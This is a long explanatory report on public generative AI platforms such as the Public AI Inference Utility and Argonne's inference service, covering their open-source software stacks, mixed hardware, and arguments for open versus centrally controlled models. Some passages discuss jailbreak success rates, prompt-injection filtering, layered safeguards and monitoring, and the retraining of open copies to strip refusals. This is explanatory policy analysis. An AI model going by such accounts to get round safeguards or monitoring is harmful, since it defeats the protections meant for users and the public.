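# Public generative AI platforms built on open-source software and mixed hardware: governance and safety trade-offs

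## What a public generative AI platform is made of

A public generative AI platform is a service, run for the public or for public bodies, that lets people use AI models to write text, answer questions or interpret images. One example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit website where anyone can talk to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities trained. Another is the inference service at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which runs several dozen models for scientists at US national laboratories. "Inference" means running a trained model to get answers from it.

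Most people use generative AI through a company that owns the model, writes the software around it and owns or rents the machines. On a public platform, different organisations usually take on these roles, because the institutions that train public models rarely run services. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), written by the Utility's team at its launch, argues that national supercomputing centres have the computing power but no arrangements for serving the public around the clock. Another organisation has to put the rest together. The complete system, from the chips to the chat window, is called the full stack.

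### From the chip to the chat window

The chip is the bottom layer of the platform. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the chip multiplies and adds to produce an answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the chip has to read all the weights of a model like Apertus from memory again. The speed at which a chip reads from memory therefore matters as much as the speed at which it calculates.

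In the usual format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion needs about 140. An ordinary server processor (CPU) can run the smaller model at a useful speed, but the larger one needs accelerators, which are chips designed for AI arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia is the largest maker. Its A100, a common older chip, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model has to be spread over several.

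The next layers above the chip are the driver, which lets the operating system send work to the chip, and a library of kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on one kind of chip. Engineers tune kernels to a chip's memory and circuits, and a kernel for an Nvidia GPU will not run on a chip of another design. Software is tied to hardware more at this layer than at any other. The machine-learning framework above it hides much of the difference between chips. A programmer using PyTorch, the most widely used framework, describes a model's calculations once, and PyTorch calls the kernels for the chip in use, if they exist.

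The inference engine loads the model's weights, takes in prompts from many users at once and sends back tokens. Both the Utility and Argonne use vLLM, an open-source engine that owes its speed largely to two techniques, continuous batching and PagedAttention. Continuous batching lets a new request join the group on the chip as soon as another one finishes, instead of waiting for the whole group. A model keeps intermediate results for every token of a conversation, and PagedAttention saves memory by storing these in small blocks wherever there is room. Older engines set aside one long stretch of memory per user and wasted much of it.

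Choosing an engine involves a trade-off between speed and choice of hardware. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025) chose vLLM for the Argonne service partly because it runs on GPUs from AMD as well as Nvidia. They acknowledge in *FIRST*, their paper on the service's software, that Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, may be faster on some Nvidia hardware. Operators now have more engines to choose from. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the engine behind its own production services in October 2026, according to Riley (2026) in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*.

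An engine can run a model only if it has code for that model's design. Missing support can delay a launch, and it nearly delayed the launch of Apertus, because vLLM gained support for the model only weeks before the model's release.

Three more layers sit between the engine and the user:

- The guardrail is a filter outside the model that blocks or changes prompts or answers.
- The gateway checks who is asking, limits how much each person may send, and picks a server for the request.
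- The chat interface is the page on which the user types. Both platforms use Open WebUI, whose source code is public.

A gateway adds a step to every request. Tanikanti and colleagues measured the effect by running Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs. At one request per second, the median wait was 9.2 seconds through their gateway and 3.0 seconds when requests went straight to vLLM. When they sent 1,000 requests at once, the gateway was faster, at 46.9 seconds compared with 80.2 without it. The gateway queued requests that would otherwise have overloaded vLLM. The second result is more relevant to a public service, which has to handle many users at once.

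### What "open" means at each layer

Hardly anything is open at the chip level. A public body can buy an Nvidia or Intel processor and study its manuals, but the maker owns the design. Drivers and kernel libraries vary in how open they are. Nvidia keeps most of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, proprietary, while AMD publishes the source code of most of its equivalent, ROCm. For frameworks and the software built on them, "open" has its ordinary meaning, which is that a licence lets anyone read, change and share the source code. PyTorch and vLLM are both open in this sense.

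Some projects want all of their software to be open source. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* presents a planned AI product "assembled entirely out of open source components". *OGX* (Arceo and Murthy, 2026) describes an open-source, vendor-neutral application server that connects models to the programs people use.

Models are harder to classify, because nobody can read a model's trained parameters, or weights, the way a programmer reads code. Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through its owner's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and run them on their own machines, even if the maker has published nothing else. The makers of a fully open model also publish its training code and its training data, or at least a full account of the data. People use these terms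 loosely. Argonne, for example, calls its catalogue a collection of open-source models, though most of them are only open-weight.

Whether a model is "fully open" depends on many separate questions. The European Open Source AI Index, a project with Dutch research funding, assesses models on fourteen of them, including the openness of the data, the weights at different stages, the code and the documentation, as well as the ease of access and the licence. Its entry for *Apertus*, last updated in September 2025, gives the model good marks for data, weights and code, but lists as missing a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a packaged version on Ollama (a popular tool for running models at home) and a free endpoint. Most of those gaps have since closed. The team published a technical report in September 2025 and a peer-reviewed paper in July 2026, and free access through Public AI began almost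 immediately.

Openly licensed models can also come with conditions on access. To download Apertus 1.5, users must provide a name and email address and accept an acceptable-use policy along with the Apache 2.0 licence, an ordinary open-source licence that allows commercial use.

### One request through the Public AI Inference Utility

The fullest account of what happens when someone asks Apertus a question is *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, a post by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues on Amazon's blog for business partners. Two of its four authors work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and one works for Intel. The fourth, Joshua Tan, founded Public AI. The post is useful for identifying the platform's components but is a poor guide to their merits, because AWS and Intel sell the products it recommends.

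The question passes through an Amazon content delivery network and an Amazon firewall to Open WebUI, the chat page. Another Amazon service, Cognito, handles the login. Developers can skip the chat page and send requests from their own programs. Either way, the request reaches a gateway. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) identifies it as LiteLLM, an open-source program that presents many models through one address. LiteLLM applies each user's limits, has the filter check the text, and forwards the request to a running copy of vLLM. For the Apertus model with 8 billion parameters (8B), that copy runs on Amazon servers with Intel Xeon processors and no accelerator, while the 70-billion version (70B) runs on servers with GPUs. The answer returns along the same route.

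The filter is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a proprietary service. Public AI set it up to catch personal data, abuse and prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model disregard its operator's instructions. Jourdan and colleagues add that it blocks prohibited topics. Public AI measured a 5 to 8 percent increase in delay from the filter. Outsiders can download the model and read the engine's code, but they cannot inspect how Amazon's filter decides which questions get through. At launch, Public AI told users that "Everything is open source!" That is true of the front end and the app, whose code it linked to, but not of the filter.

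The published design still seems to match the service's software, but the hardware has changed. Public AI's June 2026 account lists the same chat page and filter, and also names the gateway. At the launch in September 2025, both sizes of Apertus ran on three groups of eight A100s in Zurich, for which Public AI budgeted about $124,000 in AWS credits over three months, or some $1,700 per GPU per month. The engineers sized this for about 2,500 simultaneous users, half of what they believed Meta had seen at the launch of Llama 3. From the end of November 2025, they brought in the Intel servers, which now run the 8B Apertus, EuroLLM, Spain's ALIA models and others from public institutions. The GPU half of the design is now less well documented than the Intel half, because neither post names the machines that have run the 70B model since the first credits, although Public AI was still offering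 a 70B Apertus in July 2026.

The evidence for choosing Intel's processors is also thin. Jourdan and colleagues call them a cost-effective alternative to accelerators for small models, but the only figure they give, up to 40 percent more performance, compares the new Intel servers with the previous generation, so it doesn't show whether a GPU would have been cheaper.

Jourdan and colleagues stress that the Zurich data centre kept requests and user data within Swiss jurisdiction, which can be true only of the requests that went there. Public AI sent what it calls a significant portion of its traffic to two other partners, the cloud company Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. In October 2026 Public AI still listed both on its home page, along with AWS, Intel, the cloud company Cudo Compute and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure.

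Figures on use are vague. Jourdan and colleagues write of thousands of active users a day and thousands at once at the peak.

Public AI's money comes from many small sources. The project discloses that it has no legal entity of its own, operates under the nonprofit Metagov, and receives grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Donated GPU time and advertising subsidies support free access. When Hugging Face (2025), the company behind the main website for sharing models, added Public AI to its list of providers, developers could make up to 20 free requests a minute. In 2025 the team hoped that states and institutions would provide long-term funding and that paid tiers would help. Until they do, the service depends on the goodwill of the companies and centres that lend it machines.

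### Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative developed Apertus. The initiative is led by Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the first version, lists contributors from ten institutions, including a law firm.

The first version of Apertus appeared on 2 September 2025 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 40 percent of them in languages other than English. EPFL said at the time that the text covered more than 1,000 languages; the peer-reviewed paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, 2026) gives the number as about 1,800. The developers used only publicly available data, removed personal information, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if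 they opted out after the text was collected. They published the weights, including snapshots taken during training, along with the data, code and documentation. The funding is easier to trace than Public AI's. According to EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer, the ETH Board (which oversees the federal institutes) provided funding, and the telecommunications company Swisscom gave support.

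Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team continued training the first models, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. The new models accept images and audio as well as text. They can take in about 262,000 tokens at a time, four times as many as before, and can optionally reason before answering. Public AI put both sizes online the same day and required no login for the 8B model, as it reported in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

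That post lists the intermediate snapshots among the things anyone can inspect, but a few paragraphs earlier it promises them for the coming weeks, along with a technical report and benchmark results. So on the day of release, version 1.5 was less open than its predecessor, and outsiders could not yet check its performance against the developers' own figures. To run the model, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page on Hugging Face directs users to a modified copy of vLLM until the official one supports it. The same page warns that the model comes with no output filter. The developers handle requests to delete personal data by changing their training data and issuing new weights at least twice a year. They urge everyone who runs Apertus to update every six months, and any faster response is up to the operator.

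"Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announcement. Its known users tend to have reasons to keep control of their text. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs a local copy to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The team has also made Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for smaller machines, which CSCS (2026) presented with the release. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website still listed version 1.5 as current in November 2026, and Public AI expects Apertus 2 within months.

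### The Argonne inference service

Argonne's service is public in a narrower sense: it belongs to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which the US Department of Energy funds, but the general public cannot use it. Staff and users of the laboratory log in with their existing accounts. Researchers at other Department of Energy laboratories can get access on request. Woodie (2026) reported in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* that users at twelve laboratories could join through the Genesis Mission, the department's AI programme for science.

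Tanikanti and colleagues report that a trial version of ALCF's inference service went into operation in July 2024, and that in about ten months 76 people sent it 8.7 million requests and received over 10 billion tokens. More than half of the requests came in 49 large batches, so this was heavy use by a few scientists, very different from the traffic of a public chatbot. ALCF dates the full deployment to 2025, and *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) announced the public launch on 26 May 2026. ALCF says it runs its own models partly because a company can change a hosted model without notice, which makes it difficult to repeat an experiment.

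In August 2026 Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, a talk at an Argonne training course, listed four machines:

| Machine | Accelerator | Nodes for inference | Accelerators in all | Route from the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Nvidia A100 | 10 | 80 | Through Globus Compute |
| Metis | SambaNova SN40L | 6 | 96 | Direct |
| Minerva | Nvidia B200 | 8 | 64 | Direct |
| Tara | Nvidia GH200 | 672 | 2,688 | None listed |

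Tara would be much larger than the other three, but Salim describes no connection to it, and ALCF's *AI Inference* lists both Minerva and Tara as future additions. Metis has grown fast from the two nodes it had in December 2025 (ALCF, 2025). It is also the only one of the four without Nvidia chips. According to ALCF's *System Overview*, SambaNova, a Californian company, sells it as a complete platform of hardware and software built around a processor that is not a GPU.

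The machines look alike to users because the gateway accepts requests in the format that OpenAI made standard, but their hardware and software differ. Sophia runs vLLM and offers more than thirty models. Metis runs SambaNova's own serving software, and ALCF lists only two models for it in its user guide, with no batch processing and no tool calling (the ability of a model to operate other programs). Both models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, are also available on Sophia, so a scientist can send the same prompt to the same model on two unrelated kinds of chip.

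Because the platform runs many models on limited hardware, users sometimes have to wait. Five of Sophia's ten nodes keep popular models loaded. The other five rotate among the remaining models, and the first person to request one that isn't loaded may wait 10 to 15 minutes. The catalogue also changes. In 2025 it included several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the August 2026 list has none.

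Tanikanti and colleagues present the system as a way to do without commercial cloud infrastructure. The models do run on the laboratory's own machines, but requests to Sophia pass through Globus Compute, a service for sending jobs to research computers, which Globus hosts on AWS. Requests to Metis and Minerva do not take this route. The safety features the paper describes control who may log in and which code may run. They do not include a filter on prompts and answers. Omitting one may be reasonable for a few hundred identified scientists but would be harder to defend on a website open to everyone.

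### Two separate choices

Public AI and Argonne both use mostly open software and more than one kind of chip. The two choices often appear together in arguments for public AI, but an operator can make either one alone. Argonne's 2024 trial version ran open models on an open engine, using only Nvidia A100 accelerators. Anthropic, by contrast, serves Claude, a closed model, on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips.

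Platforms mix hardware in two ways. In Public AI's published design, each size of Apertus runs on its own kind of chip, so a user who stays with one model stays with one kind of hardware. Argonne runs identical models on different chips, so a model's answers might depend on which chip it runs on.

The choices can also get in each other's way. On Metis, Argonne gained its second kind of accelerator by giving up the open engine.

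## The case for open platforms that run on many kinds of chip

The groups that want public AI platforms to use open models, open software and several kinds of chip have different aims. Some want a public service comparable to a library or a water supply. Technology companies want a larger market and few restrictions on models that anyone can download. Others want governments to stop depending on a company's permission. Their reasons overlap enough to make one case, although hardly anyone argues all of it.

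### Who makes the case

In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue for open platforms run as a public service, though they criticise open-source AI as much as they defend it. Ordinary free software spread because people could run it on cheap computers. A large model is useless until someone pays for accelerators, engineers and further training, and few organisations outside the big companies can. Publishing the weights therefore does little by itself to widen access. Tan, Vincent and colleagues call for public money to run and refine models as well as train them, and for everyone who wants to build on competitive models to have access to them. Under their proposal, publicly accountable institutions would host the models, which could include universities and nonprofits as well as governments, and private firms would make commitments on openness,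 safety and community control.

*Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out a six-level scale for judging such projects by how open they are, what public purpose they serve and how far public institutions control them. At the lowest level, a company shares a component, as Meta did with PyTorch. The fifth level is a fully open system that depends on commercial computers, and the sixth is a system whose data, models and computers are all public. The paper's example of the sixth is ALIA, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. But when people use ALIA through the Public AI Inference Utility, it runs on Amazon's servers, so a model's training and its daily running need separate grades.

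The companies set out their reasons in Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others also signed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), the letter followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, many of the most popular of which are Chinese. The signatories argue that open weights spread AI into factories, hospitals and classrooms, make developers and chipmakers compete, and leave customers in control of what they build. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, but they do not ask for public platforms.

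Most of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. At first, none of the 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Intel, SambaNova and Open WebUI are among the signatories that supply the Utility or Argonne.

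These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they help to explain why the signatories call for open weights, which create demand for Nvidia's chips, and say nothing about opening CUDA, the software that ties customers to those chips. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this "strategic market openness", where a firm gives away something valuable to serve its wider goals, such as setting a standard or selling another product. Google, for example, released the machine-learning framework TensorFlow for free, and it worked especially smoothly with Google's own TPU chips. The public-service camp has interests too. Tan's project, Public AI, and some of his co-authors' institutions could expect a share of the public money they call for.

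Grogan (2026) argues in a single-author preprint, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that a government should hold the weights of its models itself, so that no company can veto a lawful use. The argument starts from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Tan and colleagues are concerned instead with whether the public can hold anyone to account. An open-weight model serves both aims, but people who found Anthropic's refusal reassuring will see the loss of the company's veto, Grogan's main benefit, as a drawback.

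### Answering for what the platform does

A public body has to justify what its services do, and it cannot justify the behaviour of a system it cannot check. Grogan writes, "The government cannot verify what it cannot inspect". The owner of a hosted closed model decides what outsiders may check, so a public body should use models that it can hold and examine for itself.

Tan and colleagues write that when researchers test a model through its owner's service, the owner may monitor their work or cut off their access. The researchers often cannot tell whether they are testing the version the public uses. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments make audit access a condition of funding, keep a copy of each version, and separate the organisation that runs the machines from the one under evaluation.

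This argument supports fully open models, such as Apertus, much better than open-weight ones. Tan and colleagues accept that without the training data and methods, outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims or fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Grogan overlooks this difference and treats OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is only open-weight, as a solution.

Even full openness helps only if people with the necessary skill inspect the model, and if studying its internals reveals faults that ordinary testing would miss. The copy they examine must also be the one that answers the public. The duty to justify covers the whole service, so a proprietary guardrail like the Utility's leaves part of that duty unmet.

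### The power to leave

A supplier has little reason to hold down prices or keep its promises if it knows a customer cannot leave. Open weights let a platform move its model to another host. An open inference engine lets it take the serving software along, and kernels for several kinds of chip let it change hardware. A platform with all three should get better terms even if it never moves, because its suppliers know it could. The signatories of Nvidia's letter appeal to this idea when they say customers don't want to be "locked into a single provider". Grogan thinks governments should keep several AI vendors for this reason, and should be willing to exclude one.

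Neither text extends the argument to chips. Grogan even names Nvidia as having the clearest hardware advantage, so a government that followed the advice could stop depending on its model supplier and still depend on one chipmaker. Sieker and colleagues do address this dependence, describing CUDA as a walled garden that customers have good reasons to stay in because it has a rich set of machine-learning libraries and is better than its rivals at making many GPUs work together.

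Engineers have proposed several ways out:

- *xLLM Technical Report* (2025), on an inference engine, sets out plans for a software layer that gives different chips a common interface, so that a model can move between them without changes to its code.
- *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), written for researchers who simulate atoms and molecules, recommends collective bargaining. Research groups would agree on a short list of operations that they all need and approach chipmakers together, instead of each negotiating for its own kernels.
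- *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model for "SovereignAI", describes training across several clouds and writing in-house software to serve the model.

The second proposal would suit public platforms well, since many of them run the same few models on the same engine.

A threat to leave works only if suppliers believe it. The platform must be able to afford to move, another supplier must have room for it, and its business must be worth keeping. The last condition is hard for the Utility to meet because it runs partly on donated computing time, and a donor would lose little if it left. Foster points out that cloud companies such as Amazon let customers switch easily between models, including competitors' models, while keeping control of the computing power that runs them all. Customers may therefore still find it hard to change clouds.

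### A copy that nobody can take back

The owner of a hosted model can change, restrict or retire it at any time, but cannot do this to a copy on somebody else's machine. A service that people rely on should therefore run its own copy. Argonne does this partly to keep experiments repeatable.

Tan and colleagues use the argument against people who think free commercial chatbots already meet the public's needs. They reply that "access is not governance" and point out that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is another example of the risk.

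This argument has the firmest starting point of all, because nobody disputes that a downloaded file stays where it is. The right to use the file is less certain. Tan and colleagues note that Meta's Llama licence is explicitly revocable, so anyone who wants a platform to be permanent must choose its licences carefully.

A platform that has saved a model's weights can keep using that model, but the model will become outdated, and its developer may not release an open successor. In March 2026 Grogan described Meta's commitment to open weights as undiminished, but Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of its family because Meta is turning to closed models. Sieker and colleagues therefore want public policy to ensure that there is always at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best proprietary systems.

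Faulty or dangerous models are also permanent once released. Nvidia's letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail without anyone noticing. The operator of a public platform has to install corrections itself, because the developer cannot change or repair the platform's copy.

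### Surviving the failure of a supplier

Any supplier can go bankrupt, run out of stock or suffer an attack, and a flaw in one chip design affects every machine that uses it. A platform with several suppliers should lose only part of its service when one of them fails. Security specialists have long followed this principle. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces a rule called "Heterogeneity" from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST reasons that a mix of technologies limits the damage from any one compromise, including an attack through the supply chain, and forces attackers to find a separate way into each component. NIST also warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. The letter's signatories apply the principle to models, and call a small number of closed models "single points of failure".

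The benefit depends on suppliers failing separately, and in the chip industry they may not, because chips from rival brands can come from the same factory. Sieker and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 90 percent of the market for advanced logic chips in 2024. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits on such chips.

The remaining hardware must also be able to take over the work. If Argonne's Nvidia machines failed, most of the models in its catalogue would be unavailable, because its SambaNova machine offers so few. The Utility's Intel servers could keep the small Apertus model running but would not replace the GPUs that run the large one. Where a model can move to another kind of chip, users also need it to behave the same way there.

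### Local languages and laws

Large companies build first for large markets. A public body that holds a model's weights can serve people the market neglects, because it can train the model further on its own language, laws and records without sending those records to a company. According to Tan and colleagues, Sweden's GPT-SW3 began because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. In a policy brief, Bertelsmann Stiftung makes the political argument that AI is becoming part of Europe's basic infrastructure while a small group of non-European firms develops and governs it. Grogan makes a military argument, which involves training open-weight models on classified data on machines with no outside connection.

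Local efforts can spread resources too thinly. Tan and colleagues write that Europe's many single-language projects divided public computing power until none had enough to build a leading model. European institutions have since turned to broadly multilingual models. The largest such project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and has more than 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues still call its models' quality unremarkable compared with families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Users seem similarly unimpressed by publicly minded models in general. In January 2026, Meta's small Llama 3.1 had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 170,000 for OLMo 3, a fully open model of similar size.

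These figures show that the strongest downloadable models come mostly from companies that keep their training data private, while the models most open to inspection are usually weaker. A platform that adapts a company's open-weight model therefore performs better, but its operators are less able to explain the result.

### Who pays for it

All of these benefits require an operator with money and skilled staff for many years, and safety work is one of the costs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research products whose makers cannot afford continuous testing and monitoring. They also consider whether governments could regulate private AI instead, and argue that rules can prevent harm but do little to guarantee that people get a service they can use.

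Advocates of public AI platforms find it harder to answer the objection that public technology projects are often slow, wasteful and open to capture by private interests. They point to successes such as GPS, the internet and CERN, and argue that governments could better direct the money they already spend on AI. These examples show that public bodies can build remarkable things, but they are weaker evidence that a public body can keep a chat service attractive while private competitors improve theirs every few months.

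Public money could also help the companies that the platforms are meant to balance. Tan and colleagues observe that Meta and similar firms would gain from publicly funded inference, since cheaper inference makes the products built on it more valuable. Sieker and colleagues have a similar worry about hardware, that "sovereign" AI on commercial computers may strengthen the firms that already dominate. They want governments to tie computing power to clear public goals, and to begin any large programme by finding out which institutions need computing power and how much.

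## The case for keeping control with one operator or supplier

Some AI companies and safety researchers want a single operator to keep the weights of a powerful model, so that the operator can monitor its use and switch it off if it proves dangerous. Chip and cloud companies, with support from the US government, want customers to buy the whole stack from one supplier, because that supplier can then build and test the parts together. Both arguments often lead to the same purchase from a large American company, but they rest on different assumptions, so a public body can accept one and reject the other.

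### Watching, repairing and withdrawing a model

Every known safeguard sometimes fails. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers have become better at training models to resist attack, but skilled attackers still succeed about half the time when given ten attempts.

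Developers combine several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. They train the model to refuse, filter prompts and answers during use, and monitor for signs of misuse afterwards. Suppose that three safeguards each stop nine attacks out of ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If any trick that defeats one also defeats the others, one in ten gets through. Monitoring adds a lot because it works so differently from training and filtering. An attacker can disguise the purpose of one request, but a pattern across hundreds of requests is harder to hide.

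Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It set out to make the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its training), detect the jailbreaks that succeeded, and use them to improve its defences. Small models called classifiers checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method depends on Anthropic seeing the traffic, so the company cannot learn from a jailbreak on somebody else's machine.

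An operator that monitors its users can also stop attacks early. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about a 7 percent chance. Closing the account after three attempts reduces the attacker's overall chance to about 19 percent. Somebody with a private copy of the model can try a hundred times and will almost certainly succeed, or can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Real operators gain less than this calculation implies because attackers open new accounts.

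The owner of a hosted model also has to correct it only once, and every user gets the new version at their next request. When an open-weight model such as Apertus is corrected, each operator has to install the correction separately.

A public platform that runs an open-weight model still has some of these powers. It can monitor its own users, retrain its own copy and take that copy offline, but it has no control over copies that other people run. A user blocked by Anthropic has to find a different model, while one blocked by the Public AI Inference Utility can download Apertus and keep using it at home. The safety argument is therefore a case for one operator having exclusive possession of the weights, not just for careful operation.

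Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never regain sole possession of them. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says that nobody can contain such models after release and that others can retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest full edition, carries more weight because more than 100 experts contributed to it and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report considers misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As reads the report as giving these reasons: users can remove safeguards more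 easily, developers find it harder to monitor use, and nobody can recall all the copies.

An operator that is unsure of a model's risks has reason to delay publishing the weights, because it can release them later but cannot take them back. People keep discovering what a model can do long after its release, as they find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other programs, so reassuring results from early tests may not hold. Delay also has a drawback, since open weights can be critical for countries that could never afford to train a leading model, according to the newsletter's account of the report.

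### What the safety argument assumes

Keeping a model's weights private protects people only while nothing equally dangerous is available elsewhere. The 2025 update estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities by months. That delay may help a great deal if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find, but very little if nobody prepares.

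A Lawfare article on export controls questions whether denying access works for long. It accepts that controls might be justified for a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, but notes that three years of chip restrictions did not hold Chinese developers back. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical users, and popularity is a poor measure of danger, but the figures suggest that someone who loses access to one model is unlikely to be left without another.

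The operator must also be able to recognise misuse. A criminal and a network's owner may send identical requests for a program that searches the network for weaknesses. The weights must stay secret, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Finally, the operator must be willing to act on what it sees, even if that means turning away paying customers or shutting down a popular product.

For public platforms, the argument from irreversibility applies mainly to the decision to publish a model. If Public AI stopped serving Apertus, the weights would still be on Hugging Face. Hosting a published model adds some risk by making it easier for unskilled people to use, but it also brings users to a service whose operator can apply a filter and keep records. Irreversibility should therefore worry a government that pays to train a powerful new open model much more than one that pays to run an existing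 one.

The case for central control also depends on how much harm a model could do. A small model that translates documents for a Swiss canton can make embarrassing mistakes, but the canton can correct these without controlling every copy in the world. Control over copies matters more when a model could help a beginner attack a power grid. CFG stresses that release is permanent, but it still rejects a simple choice between open and closed for advanced models.

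### One supplier for the whole stack

The engineering argument for a single supplier is that it can limit the number of combinations that need testing. A public platform's chips, kernels, inference engine, model and gateway may come from five organisations that release updates at different times, and an update to one part can break another. A platform with three kinds of chip, four models and two versions of its engine has 24 combinations to test, and a fault may appear in only one of them. A supplier that sells everyone the same fixed configuration can test it thoroughly, and when one customer finds a fault, it can send the repair to all of them. Apertus 1.5, for example, needs a modified copy of vLLM to run, and such a supplier would solve that kind of problem before delivery.

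An integrated supplier should also get more speed from the same chips. Its engineers know a new chip's design before outsiders do and can write kernels for it in advance. Accelerators that share a large model exchange results many times for each token, so the links between them also affect speed. Nvidia designs the accelerators, the links and much of the software. Argonne's engineers chose vLLM but accepted that Nvidia's own engine might be faster on some Nvidia machines.

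Nvidia calls its version of this offer the "AI factory", a data centre that turns electricity and data into tokens. Customers can buy the computers, networking and software as a tested design. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that "AI factories are among the most complex systems ever built" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack*). A single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers has 1.3 million parts. Few public bodies employ people who could find a fault in such a machine, and the rest have good reason to want its maker involved.

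Huang was promoting a joint product with Palantir, an American company that makes software for analysing large datasets. It combines Palantir's data platform with Nvidia's open Nemotron models and Nvidia's software for solving planning problems such as delivery routes. Customers can run it in their own buildings, in a rented data centre or in a cloud. The first customer is Nvidia, which uses it to manage its supply chain. The companies call the design "sovereign" because customers keep control of their data. Stanciuc objects that customers do not control the software, the models or the accelerators, and describes the offer as "Sovereignty over the contents, dependency on the machinery." This objection is somewhat overstated for the models, since a customer could keep a copy of Nemotron and run it elsewhere. Palantir's proprietary software would be much harder to replace.

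The last advantage is that a single supplier with a support contract has to find a fault, whichever part of the system it is in. When a chatbot starts giving nonsensical answers, the cause may be a faulty chip, a badly written kernel, a bug in the engine or the model itself. Separate suppliers can each blame another. The volunteers and companies who maintain an open-source engine have no obligation to its users, and a public body with three engineers may not be able to find the cause alone.

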